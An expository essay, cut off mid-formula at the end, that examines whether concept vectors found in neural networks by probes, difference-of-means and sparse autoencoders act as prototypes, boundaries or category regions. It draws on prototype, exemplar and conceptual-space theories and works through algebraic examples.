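# Do concept directions in neural networks correspond to prototypes or to category regions?

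## What concept directions, prototypes and category regions are

A concept direction is a vector inside a trained neural network along which researchers take some concept, such as "animal" or "factual", to vary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, use these vectors to detect concepts and to strengthen or weaken them while a network runs. Psychologists and philosophers, who have studied concepts for much longer, also often describe them in geometric terms. On one family of views, a category has a prototype, a central or best example, and people judge membership by similarity to it. On another, a category is a region, the set of all points in some space that count as members. The same vector can stand for quite different things, so its numbers alone don't show whether a concept direction corresponds to either.

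A vector for the concept "bird" could be a location, the point where a typical bird such as a robin lies. It could be the perpendicular to a boundary between birds and everything else, which gives the direction from non-birds to birds but not where the birds lie beyond the boundary. Or it could be an axis along which "birdness" increases, with penguins low and robins high. These interpretations differ on how to classify a point twice as far along the vector as the robin. If the vector marks a location, the point is a worse example of a bird than the robin because it lies beyond that location. If the vector is perpendicular to a boundary, the point is no more or less a bird than anything else on that side. If the vector is an axis of birdness, the point is more of a bird than the robin.

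### How researchers obtain the vectors

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabelled pictures. This version computes 261 activations for every image, most of them for small square patches. Each activation has 768 numbers, so each patch is a point in a 768-dimensional activation space.

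A common way to find a concept in that space is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes activations as input and predicts whether the concept is present. It computes a score

s(a) = w·a + b

for an activation a, and its answer is "bird" when the score is positive. The boundary is the flat surface where the score equals zero. If two points both lie on that surface, w·a has the same value at both, so the product of w with the difference between them is zero. The weight vector w is therefore perpendicular to the boundary. Note that w alone does not fix where the boundary sits; that takes the number b as well. Together they define a half-space, everything on one side of a flat cut.

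Kim and colleagues' *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, which uses a probe to explain image classifiers. The user collects pictures that show a concept, say stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user takes the dot product of this vector and the gradient of the zebra score. A positive product means that a very small step along the vector raises the score. The test doesn't measure the effect of large steps, where the location reading and the axis reading disagree.

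A simpler method is to average the activations of a set of examples, which gives their centroid. Of all these vectors, the centroid most resembles a prototype, because it is a point in the middle of the bird activations. It may not lie near any actual bird, though. If the activations form a ring, for example, the centroid falls in the empty center. More often, researchers compute a difference of means, which is the centroid of examples with the concept minus the centroid of examples without it. The result depends as much on the examples without the concept, called the contrast set, as on the examples with it.

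In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained classifier with a close variant of this method. They take the mean activation of the concept pictures and subtract the mean of concept and random pictures pooled together. With equal numbers of both, the result is exactly half the difference of means, so it points in the same direction. They sampled 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones at a time, and averaged over 30 fresh draws of the random set. The method was up to 63.6 times faster than training a classifier and gave similar vectors. They also show that, if both sets follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread in every direction, the vector between the averages is perpendicular to a standard linear classifier's boundary. They call these assumptions strong, but the result still means that how a vector was computed does not settle what it stands for,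 because the vector between two averages can also be the perpendicular to a boundary.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled examples. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … , with nearly all the coefficients z equal to zero.

Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 vectors, about eight of them active for any one patch, that reproduced more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activations. Researchers look at the inputs that give a vector a large coefficient and name the feature accordingly. The best-known example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this feature responds to mentions of the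 bridge in different languages, indirect descriptions of it and even images. It reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present, but may respond weakly to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. This graded response resembles typicality at first sight.

Ordinary SAEs yield different dictionaries from one training run to the next, so in the DINOv2 study Fel and colleagues required every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which they approximated with 128,000 cluster centres. This affects how to interpret the features, because each vector is then a point inside the cloud of data as well as a direction. Vectors in an ordinary SAE need not lie where activations occur.

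### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Fel and colleagues' formal version requires an activation to equal a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, with only a few nonzero weights. The dictionary must have many more vectors than the space has dimensions, and the vectors must be nearly perpendicular to one another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

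Lee and colleagues doubt that most of those papers were testing anything. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis covers all features, and it is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers some features, so no counterexample can refute it, since any feature that fails may not be one of those covered. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only once its author specifies a model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

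Whether experimenters find a direction for a concept can depend on how they define the concept and on the dataset, layer and model they use. In a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers redefined the feature as "my stone" against "your stone", probes on the fourth layer of the same network reached 99%. GloVe, an early system that assigns one vector to each word, solved 75% of one set of analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, but under 30% of a larger set. Experimenters tend to find the clearest linear structure in a network's middle layers, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. So "the bird direction" is shorthand. It could mean the direction for pictures of birds, for the word "bird" or for statements that something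 is a bird, at a particular layer of a particular network, and these directions may differ.

Lee and colleagues then propose a definition with two parts. A feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an error below a chosen tolerance on the chosen data. The network uses that representation if intervening on it produces the matching change in output. Neither part determines which reading of the vector is right. A tight cluster of birds around a robin would meet the first requirement, provided a flat boundary could separate it from the rest, and so would birds strung out along an axis.

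According to *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), linear probes work for many concepts in many modern networks, but a concept that a probe can separate need not have a consistent direction that one could use to manipulate it. The paper also defines a much stricter condition, additive linearity, which a successful probe does not establish. Under this condition, changing a concept from one value to another shifts the activation by the same vector in every pair of inputs that differ only in that respect. For example, turning a sparrow into a mouse would have to shift the activation by the same vector as turning an eagle into a wolf.

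Some of the exceptions that Lee and colleagues list look more like prototypes than directions. They report "centroid affinity" representations, which encode information as closeness to a centre, for handwritten digits in DINOv2 and for the word "an" in the language model GPT-2 Large.

### Prototypes, exemplars and boundaries in psychology

The prototype view grew out of the finding that people agree on which members of a category are good examples of it. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) studied what makes these members good examples. They had 400 students list the attributes of items from six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items in each. Four of the categories had a single attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Rosch and Mervis then weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each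 item by adding up the weights of its attributes. The items with high scores were the ones people had rated as typical. Typical items also shared the fewest attributes with other categories, so typicality depends partly on contrast between categories.

In *Principles of Categorization*, a later work, Rosch states the prototype view more cautiously than it is usually presented. She holds that most categories lack clear-cut boundaries and that people manage by attending to clear cases. One can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it would be odd to say so of a robin. In a sentence about twenty birds twittering on a telephone wire, "sparrows" can replace "birds" but "turkeys" cannot. Rosch uses "prototype" to mean such judgments of how typical a member is, and calls talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction". In her view, these judgments do not reveal what people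 store, since several kinds of memory could produce them. Similarly, a graded network response that is strongest for robins would be a typicality effect, but it would not show that the network stores a representation of a typical bird.

*Natural categories* (1978) concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no sharp boundaries. Thirty students judged twice whether each item in 540 item-category pairs belonged to its category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends, both with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

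The exemplar account does without a summary of the category altogether. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge a new item purely by its similarity to remembered ones. In the version that Robert Nosofsky generalised to continuous dimensions, each remembered item m contributes a similarity that falls off exponentially with its distance from the new item x, and the probability of answering "bird" is

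P(bird) = (summed similarity to remembered birds) / (summed similarity to all remembered items).

*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* applies the same sum to typicality judgments. In this account, a robin is typical because it resembles many remembered birds, and people don't need to store an average bird in memory.

This makes the two accounts hard to tell apart, but Medin and Schaffer found a case where their predictions differ. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) revisit it in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*. The items are shapes with four two-valued features, and the centre of category A is 1111. Item 1110 shares three features with that centre and item 1010 only two, so people who rely on a prototype should do better on 1110. But 1010 differs by a single feature from two other studied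 members of A and from no member of category B, whereas 1110 has one such neighbour in A and two in B. People did better on 1010, so closeness to individual studied items mattered more than closeness to the centre.

That result does not always generalise. MacLellan and colleagues also discuss an older experiment in which people classified unseen prototypes more accurately than less central items they had studied, although a sum over exemplars can also favour a central item. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, point out that the advantage of exemplar models comes largely from artificial categories with complicated boundaries. It disappeared in a study of 10,000 natural images and over 500,000 human decisions. The laboratory results therefore favour neither side for the high-dimensional inputs that networks process.

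In the decision-bound theory of F. Gregory Ashby and colleagues, people learn to divide a perceptual space into regions, one for each response, and classify an item by the region it falls in. Their responses vary near a boundary because perception is noisy. In the usual version of the theory, people answer faster and more confidently the further an item lies from the boundary, so the easiest items are the extreme ones, not necessarily the central ones. This is the closest psychological theory to a linear probe, except that its boundaries can curve.

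### Conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors described prototypes and regions within one geometric framework. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) starts from quality dimensions, the ways people judge things to be alike or different, such as pitch, weight or brightness. Each object is a point in the space these dimensions form, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. For example, walnuts taste more like hazelnuts than like popcorn, so their points lie closer together.

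Concepts are regions in such a space. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) describes Gärdenfors's Criterion P, under which natural categories correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, so any point between two birds is also a bird. The prototype is then the centroid of the region, and items closer to it are more typical. Regions can also be derived from prototypes. Assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into Voronoi cells. With straight-line distance, each cell is convex because the border between any two prototypes is flat.

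Gärdenfors therefore holds both views, and evidence for a region is not evidence against a prototype. But the two constructions can give different results. Suppose three prototypes lie on a line at 0, 1 and 5. The middle prototype's cell runs from 0.5 to 3, so the cell's centre is at 1.75, while the prototype is at 1. The outer cells extend infinitely in one direction and have no centre. If a network separated categories this way, the centre of a category's region and its best example could be different points, and a vector might lead to either.

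Convexity also has critics. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that some of the properties Gärdenfors relies on are not convex, and that combining convex properties can produce non-convex regions. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, replace convex regions with fuzzy star-shaped ones. A star-shaped region contains every straight line from its core to a member, but a line between two outlying members may leave it. This keeps the central point but drops the rule that everything between two birds is a bird. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, train a network on simple coloured shapes to represent each concept as a Gaussian, which has a centre and a spread but no sharp edge.

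These ideas may not carry over to activation space. Distances in a conceptual space are based on human judgments of similarity, whereas a network's distances result from training, which doesn't guarantee that a straight line between two activations passes through things of an intermediate kind. Lieto and colleagues similarly point out that the individual dimensions of word embeddings, which are vectors a program learns from text, have no meaning of their own, unlike dimensions such as pitch or weight.

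Fel and colleagues nevertheless base their account of DINOv2 on Gärdenfors's theory. In their Minkowski representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of several blends, each mixing a few archetypes, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours or fluffy among textures. A concept then appears as closeness to an archetype and membership in a bounded region, whereas the linear hypothesis treats it as an unbounded direction. An archetype is a corner of the region, while a prototype in the sense of Criterion P lies in the middle. A vector that leads to a corner would therefore count as a landmark without being an average.

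### Observations that would separate the readings

The simplest test is to move along the vector and see whether the evidence for the concept peaks or keeps growing. Let p be the activation of a typical bird, and consider the points t·p as t increases from 0. If the evidence depends on similarity to p, it is greatest at t = 1 and falls beyond it. If it depends on a linear score, t(w·p) + b, it grows without limit as long as w·p is positive. A linear probe's own score behaves this way whatever the network is like, so the evidence must come from elsewhere, such as the network's output or people's ratings of typicality. Beckmann and Queloz report that when Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. The concept had not faded, which fits an axis better than a location. But Claude was not using the concept any better,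 so strength of expression and goodness of example may need to be measured separately.

Another test is to blend the activations of category members and check whether the result is still a member. The midpoint between the activations of a robin and a penguin, for example, is a point that no bird produced. If birds form a convex region, it counts as a bird. It may not if the network works more like an exemplar memory, with flying birds in one clump, flightless birds in another and something else in between. The probe again can't be used to decide membership, because any blend of two points with positive scores also has a positive score. A failed test would rule out a half-space, a ball around a prototype and a polygon with archetypes at its corners, since all three are convex, but a successful test would not distinguish between them.

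The remaining test is to change the contrast set. Suppose a space has two dimensions, feathers and flight, and the centroids of birds, land mammals and aircraft are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The difference of means for "bird" is (1, 1) against mammals but (1, 0) against aircraft, where flight no longer contributes. The centroid of birds is the same in both cases. A vector that changes direction with the contrast therefore describes a difference between two groups, and cannot simply be the location of a typical bird. Human prototypes also depend partly on contrast, since Rosch and Mervis found that typical members are the ones that overlap least with other categories. If the best example of a bird changed when aircraft replaced mammals as the contrast, that would still be compatible with a prototype in Rosch's sense.

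## What a linear direction does and does not determine

Suppose a program classifies activations as birds or non-birds using two prototypes, the centroid m₁ of the birds and the centroid m₀ of the non-birds. It gives each new activation x the label of the nearer centroid. A few lines of algebra show that this program is a linear probe, even though a linear probe stores only a list of weights and a threshold.

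### From two prototypes to a flat boundary

The squared straight-line distance from x to a centroid m is |x|² − 2m·x + |m|². Subtract the distance to the birds from the distance to the non-birds:

|x − m₀|² − |x − m₁|² = 2(m₁ − m₀)·x − (|m₁|² − |m₀|²)

The term |x|² has cancelled because it is the same for both centroids, and it was the only term that was not linear in x. Halving what remains gives a score

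s(x) = (m₁ − m₀)·x − (|m₁|² − |m₀|²)/2

which is positive exactly when x is nearer to the birds. This has the form w·x + b of a linear probe, and the weight vector w is the difference of means. The boundary crosses the line between the two centroids at its midpoint, at a right angle.

With more than two categories, the same result proves that Voronoi cells are convex. The points nearer to the bird centroid than to the fish centroid form a half-space, and the same holds for each other category compared with birds. The bird cell is the overlap of these half-spaces. If two points lie in every half-space, the line segment between them does too, so the cell is convex in any number of dimensions.

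Gärdenfors's argument from prototypes to convex regions requires the same measure of distance for every category. Suppose category A centres on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and category B centres on 2 with a standard deviation of 3. If a program assigns each point to the nearer category, measuring the distance to each centre in that category's own standard deviations, A gets the points between −1 and 0.5 and B gets the points on both sides. B has a prototype, but its region is not convex because A's region splits it in two.

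### From a boundary back to prototypes

A linear boundary does not determine a unique pair of prototypes. Prototypes at (2, 0) and (0, 0) give the score 2x₁ − 2, where x₁ is a point's first coordinate, so the boundary is the line x₁ = 1. Prototypes at (5, 7) and (−3, 7) give 8x₁ − 8, which is zero on the same line, so the two pairs label every point identically. Any point on the bird side can be the bird prototype if its mirror image across the boundary is the non-bird prototype.

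Knowing the exact length of w helps only a little. If we knew that w was the difference between the prototypes, with w = (2, 0) and b = −2, the prototypes could still be (2, t) and (0, t) for any number t. In the 768 dimensions of DINOv2, the same information would leave 767 numbers undetermined.

More categories leave less freedom in where the prototypes can be, because neighbouring prototypes must mirror each other across their shared border. On a line, prototypes at 0, 1 and 5 have the same borders as prototypes at −0.5, 1.5 and 4.5. In a plane where three category regions meet at a corner, each prototype can only move along one ray from that corner. A probe for a single concept has only two categories, so it constrains the prototypes least.

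*Prototype Classification* (Graf, Bousquet and colleagues, 2009) rewrites a range of linear classifiers in terms of "generalized prototypes", pairs of points that yield the classifier's weight vector and threshold. We therefore learn very little about a probe from the fact that it can be described with prototypes, and those prototypes need not be typical of anything.

A support vector machine, a common choice of probe, looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. As *Plant Classification from Bat-Like Echolocation Signals* explains, its weight vector is a weighted sum of training points in which only the points closest to the boundary contribute. The weights of the two classes have equal totals, so in a probe for birds, the vector runs from an average of borderline non-birds to an average of borderline birds. This "bird prototype" might be an average of penguins and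 ostriches, with no contribution from robins. *A Scatter-Based Prototype Framework and Multi-Class Extension of Support Vector Machines* also analyses the method through class prototypes.

Graf and colleagues also show that the ordinary two-centroid classifier is a limit of any soft-margin classifier, one that tolerates some points inside the margin or on the wrong side. In a support vector machine with classes of equal size, more tolerance lets more points contribute, until all points have the same weight and the weighted average of each class is its centroid. So the same algorithm on the same activations can return a vector between borderline cases or a vector between centroids, depending on the tolerance setting, which most users choose for accuracy.

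Even models that have prototypes by design can put them in unrepresentative places. In learning vector quantization, a program adjusts a few labelled points so that the nearest one predicts the class. Hammer, Nebel and colleagues point out in *Generative versus Discriminative Prototype Based Classification* that modern versions do not explicitly optimize how representative these points are. One would expect this from the mirror-image argument, since a prototype can move a long way without changing any label.

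Behaviour can also fail to show whether an animal has learned prototypes or only a boundary between categories. *The Voice of Bats* modelled how greater mouse-eared bats recognise one another by their calls. The model represented each bat by its mean call and assigned new calls to the nearer mean, and it did significantly better than chance. For a single call, choosing the nearer of two means is equivalent to checking which side of a flat boundary the call falls on. The bats may well have learned mean calls, but a bat that had learned only the boundary would make the same choices.

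### Patterns and filters

So far, the weight vector has been the difference between two centroids. Most probes give a different vector because their weights also depend on how the activations scatter around those centroids. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, worked out the consequences for brain recordings, where researchers had been using classifier weights to locate the source of a signal.

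Their simplest example has two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1), so half of the weight falls on a sensor that doesn't record the brain signal at all. In another of their examples, the optimal classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

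Haufe and colleagues therefore separate two vectors. The *pattern* describes how the measurements change when the signal changes, which for the two sensors is (1, 0). The *filter* is the list of weights that best detects the signal. A filter has to pick up the signal and also cancel everything else that varies, so it leans away from the directions in which the noise is large. The pattern belongs to a model of how the data arise,

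x = a·y + noise,

where y is the signal or class label and a is the pattern. The filter w works in the opposite direction, from x back to an estimate of y. They prove that for a single filter the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data, the table of how much each measurement varies and how far each pair varies together. Anyone who has the filter and the covariance can therefore calculate the pattern. The filter alone is not enough.

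When y is a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the difference of means. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this to concept activation vectors, which are usually computed as filters, and found that in image networks the patterns lay closer than the filters to known concept directions. If a "bird direction" is supposed to show how activations change between non-birds and birds, it should be the difference of means rather than the probe's weights, which are fitted to tell the two groups apart.

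As with FastCAV, the two vectors coincide when both classes have the same spread in every direction, a condition that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also gives. If the classes share a covariance, the vectors also coincide under the slightly weaker condition that the difference of means lies along one of the principal axes of the scatter. Haufe and colleagues say that real recordings hardly ever have the uncorrelated channels that would make filters safe to interpret, and there is no obvious reason to expect activations to be less correlated.

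A pattern also includes features that tend to occur with the concept. If most of the bird pictures show sky and most of the others don't, the difference of means contains sky as well as bird. Haufe and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate processes that occur together. It does remove the weight on measurements that are unrelated to the concept and serve only to cancel noise.

### An example in two dimensions

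Suppose there are equally many birds and non-birds, with centroids at (2, 0) and (0, 0). Both classes are Gaussian, and within each class the coordinates x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it can't distinguish birds from non-birds. But its noise is positively correlated with the noise in x₁, so when x₂ is high, noise has probably raised x₁ too.

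The difference of means is (2, 0). A classifier that uses it, with the threshold at x₁ = 1, puts the boundary one standard deviation from each centroid and is right 84% of the time. The best possible classifier for this case uses

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) ≈ (5.56, −4.44),

where Σ is the covariance within each class. The negative weight on x₂ subtracts the shared noise, and accuracy rises to 95%. The vector now points about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. To check the formula of Haufe and colleagues, note that the covariance of all the data together has entries 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Multiplying w by that matrix gives about (7.56, 0), which points along the difference of means again.

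At the point (2, −3), w·x is about 24.4, compared with 11.1 at the bird centroid, so the probe scores this point as far more bird-like than the average bird. Converted to odds, the scores give about 260 to 1 that a point at the centroid is a bird, and about 160 million to 1 for (2, −3). Yet hardly any birds lie near (2, −3), because x₁ and x₂ usually move together and this point combines an average x₁ with a very low x₂. Only about four birds in a million would be that far from the centroid.

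To put a number on that, we need a distance that takes the scatter into account. The Mahalanobis distance D does so by measuring in standard deviations of the data:

D² = (x − m)·Σ⁻¹(x − m)

By this measure, (2, −3) lies 5 standard deviations from the bird centroid. The point (10, 10) lies 10 standard deviations away but gets exactly the same probe score as the centroid. A probe's score therefore does not measure typicality, even when the probe is the best possible one and the classes are very simple.

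Deleting the two vectors also has different effects. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, connect the difference of means to concept erasure, the removal of everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. A theorem they take from earlier work implies that projecting out a single direction achieves this only if that direction is the difference of means. In the example, deleting x₁ leaves two classes with identical distributions. Deleting each point's component along the probe's w leaves enough of the difference for a new classifier to be right 68% of the time, so the best direction for detecting the concept does not contain all the linear information about it.

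In practice, a probe often falls somewhere between the two vectors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is close to zero this is the optimal probe, and when λ is very large it is the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives a vector 22 degrees from the difference of means with an accuracy of 92%, and λ = 10 gives one only 4 degrees away. Researchers need some such λ in a real network, because they usually have fewer examples than dimensions and Σ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker found that in three language models the best vector for detection and the best one for steering sit at different points along this family.

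The direction a probe finds also depends on the training algorithm. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, finds the direction Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes that a support vector machine generally finds a different boundary when the classes overlap or differ in spread or size. If a flat boundary separates the training data perfectly, logistic regression also moves towards the widest-margin boundary, which depends on the borderline cases.

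### The optimal probe is also a prototype classifier

It would be tempting to conclude that the difference of means belongs to the prototype view and the optimal probe to the boundary view. The algebra doesn't allow that. Suppose the program from the start of this section still assigns each activation to the nearer centroid, but measures Mahalanobis distance instead of straight-line distance. The quadratic terms cancel as before, and half the difference between the squared distances is

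s(x) = ½(D₀² − D₁²) = (m₁ − m₀)·Σ⁻¹x + b

Comparing distances to the prototypes gives the optimal probe, with the same weights and, for equal class sizes, the same threshold. A program that makes this comparison and one that stores only w and b classify every point the same way, so no test set could distinguish them by accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark describe the same equivalence as a change of coordinates called whitening, which rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions. After whitening, the optimal probe and the difference of means point the same way, and choosing the nearer centroid by straight-line distance is correct 95% of the time, up from 84% without whitening. *Optimal Projections for Gaussian Discriminants* (2020) covers the case of several classes with a shared covariance. After a single rescaling, the class frequencies and the distances to the class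 means are enough to classify a point.

The formula also explains the odd score of the point (2, −3). A probe score depends on how much nearer a point is to one centroid than to the other. Here D₁² is 25 and D₀² is about 63, so the point is far from the birds and much farther from the non-birds. The distance D₁ alone would be a reasonable measure of typicality, but one cannot recover it from the score, which reflects only the difference.

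Classification can't always distinguish between theories of concepts. For two categories with equal scatter, a prototype theory that allows for correlated features predicts the same choices as a decision-bound theory with a flat boundary. The two theories can still make different predictions about which members of a category people or networks will treat as the best examples.

### Dependence on the contrast set

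The example with feathers and flight showed that the difference of means changes direction when the contrast set changes. A probe is even more sensitive, because its direction can change while both centroids stay fixed. If the covariance in the two-dimensional example were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the difference of means would remain (2, 0), but the optimal probe would rotate by 77 degrees to (5.56, 4.44). Two contrast sets with the same average can therefore give different probes if one varies more than the other in some direction.

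Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, treats this dependence as the normal case and always names the category that a vector starts from. Walker trained a small image network on handwritten digits and used two methods to compute vectors to the digit 0 from each of the other digits. In the first, Walker trained a linear classifier for each pair of digits. In the second, Walker matched up activations on opposite sides of the border between two digits and looked for a vector as parallel as possible to the short lines between them. The second method's vectors varied more with the starting digit. The vector from 6 to 0 was quite unlike the vector from 7 to 0, while those from 7 and 9 were similar. Walker suggests that the digits' shapes may explain this, since turning a 7 into a 0 resembles turning a 9 into a 0.

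If the vectors are differences between centroids, the vector from mammals to birds plus the vector from fish to mammals must equal the vector from fish to birds, because the mammal centroid m₂ cancels out of (m₁ − m₂) + (m₂ − m₃). Walker tested whether the digit vectors behave this way by checking whether the sum of two vectors resembled the expected third vector more than any of the alternatives. It did in most cases, and more often for the border vectors than for the classifiers' vectors. Vectors that add up this way give the categories consistent positions relative to one another, but they don't determine where the categories are in activation space, since adding the same shift to every centroid leaves their differences unchanged.

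### Where the score is highest

A linear score grows without limit along w, so no point in a half-space scores highest, and the bird centroid has no special status there. Real activations do not fill a half-space. If they fill a bounded region with flat sides, the score is highest at a corner, or along a whole edge or face if w is perpendicular to it. In the account of Fel and colleagues, the archetypes lie at these corners. Searching for the inputs that score highest on a concept direction will therefore tend to find extreme cases, even if the network stored the category as a cloud around an average member.

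The situation changes when all activations have the same length, as they do after some kinds of normalization. Let x and p both have length 1. Then

|x − p|² = |x|² + |p|² − 2x·p = 2 − 2x·p

so a larger product x·p means a smaller distance to p and nothing else. The score is highest at x = p and falls off in every direction from there. The points above a threshold form a round cap on the sphere with p at its centre. In this case a direction does act as a prototype, and classifying by a linear score is the same as classifying by similarity to a central point. Without equal lengths the equivalence disappears, because an activation can then raise x·p just by being longer.

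Normalization gives a linear score a peak, but that peak is at the centre of the cap, in the direction of whichever vector the researcher uses. Whether a typical bird sits there depends on how the vector was computed. An average bird scores highest if the vector is the bird centroid p, rescaled to length 1, but a probe's weight vector or a difference of means gives the highest score to some other point. For example, if the bird prototype m₁ and the non-bird prototype m₀ have length 1 and are 90 degrees apart, their difference, m₁ − m₀, points 45 degrees away from m₁, on the side facing away from m₀. The highest-scoring activation is therefore an exaggerated bird, with more of whatever separates birds from the contrast set. For prototypes θ degrees apart, the angle between this activation and the bird prototype is 90 − θ/2 degrees, so it grows as the categories get closer and is 80 degrees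 when the prototypes are 20 degrees apart.

### Claims that survive a change of coordinates

Several of these results depend on lengths and angles in activation space, which may not mean anything. Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by ten changes lengths and angles, but the network behaves exactly as before if we adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until its author states which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. (A group action is the mathematical term for such a set of allowed changes.) They consider three sets. Affine changes allow any invertible stretching, shearing or rotation, plus a shift. Similarities allow only rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shift. Isometries allow the same changes as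 similarities except scaling.

A difference of means and a probe's weights transform differently when the coordinates change. If every activation x becomes Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, then a displacement v between two activations becomes Av. A probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, to give the same scores. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying x₂ by ten leaves the difference of means at (2, 0) but changes the optimal probe to (5.56, −0.44), which reduces the angle between them from 39 degrees to less than 5. Dividing x₂ by ten instead changes the probe to (5.56, −44.4) and increases the angle to 83 degrees. The probe's accuracy is 95% in all three cases. The angle between a probe and a difference of means therefore depends as much on the units of the coordinates as on the concept.

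Pahde and colleagues found a practical form of this problem in a toy experiment. When they multiplied the coordinate that carried the concept by 1,000, the classifier's weight on that coordinate shrank in proportion. Small accidental weights on the other coordinates do not shrink, so they can dominate the vector's direction. The difference of means still pointed in the right direction. Rescaling the features beforehand would help, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute concept activation vectors commonly skip this step.

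Applied to the claims in this section, the three sets of changes give the following results.

| Claim | Any affine change | Similarities | Isometries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat boundary separates birds from non-birds | holds | holds | holds |
| The birds form a convex region | holds | holds | holds |
| This point is the centroid of the birds | holds | holds | holds |
| This activation is nearer to the birds in Mahalanobis distance | holds | holds | holds |
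| This activation is nearer to the birds in straight-line distance | can fail | holds | holds |
| The probe and the difference of means are parallel | can fail | holds | holds |
| This activation lies 3 units from the bird centroid | can fail | can fail | holds |

Affine changes do not favor either prototypes or regions. They preserve convexity, but they also preserve the centroid, as well as distance to the centroid if the data's own covariance sets the scale. Claims that assume straight-line distance or angle can fail under these changes. The equal-length case is among the most fragile because, unlike the other claims, it depends on where the origin is. Shifting all activations by the same amount changes which of them have equal lengths and also changes the product x·p.

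Yao and colleagues also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a rule for converting probes into displacements can be consistent under all invertible linear changes of coordinates only if it uses some further structure, such as a measure of length and angle. Researchers often copy a probe's weights and add them to activations, which assumes that the network's coordinates already provide the right measure. The conversion of Haufe and colleagues avoids this assumption because it uses the covariance matrix as the further structure, and that matrix changes along with the coordinates.

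The architecture partly determines which changes matter, so a researcher isn't entirely free to decide. In a language model's attention mechanism, the network takes dot products between a query vector from one token and key vectors from others. In the basic version, stretching all the keys in some direction and shrinking the queries to match leaves the output the same. This can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines are not a property of the function that the network computes. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, so it is no objection to measuring angles there.

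They propose another distance for keys, which measures how much the attention scores would change on average if one key replaced another:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)·Ω(k₁ − k₂),

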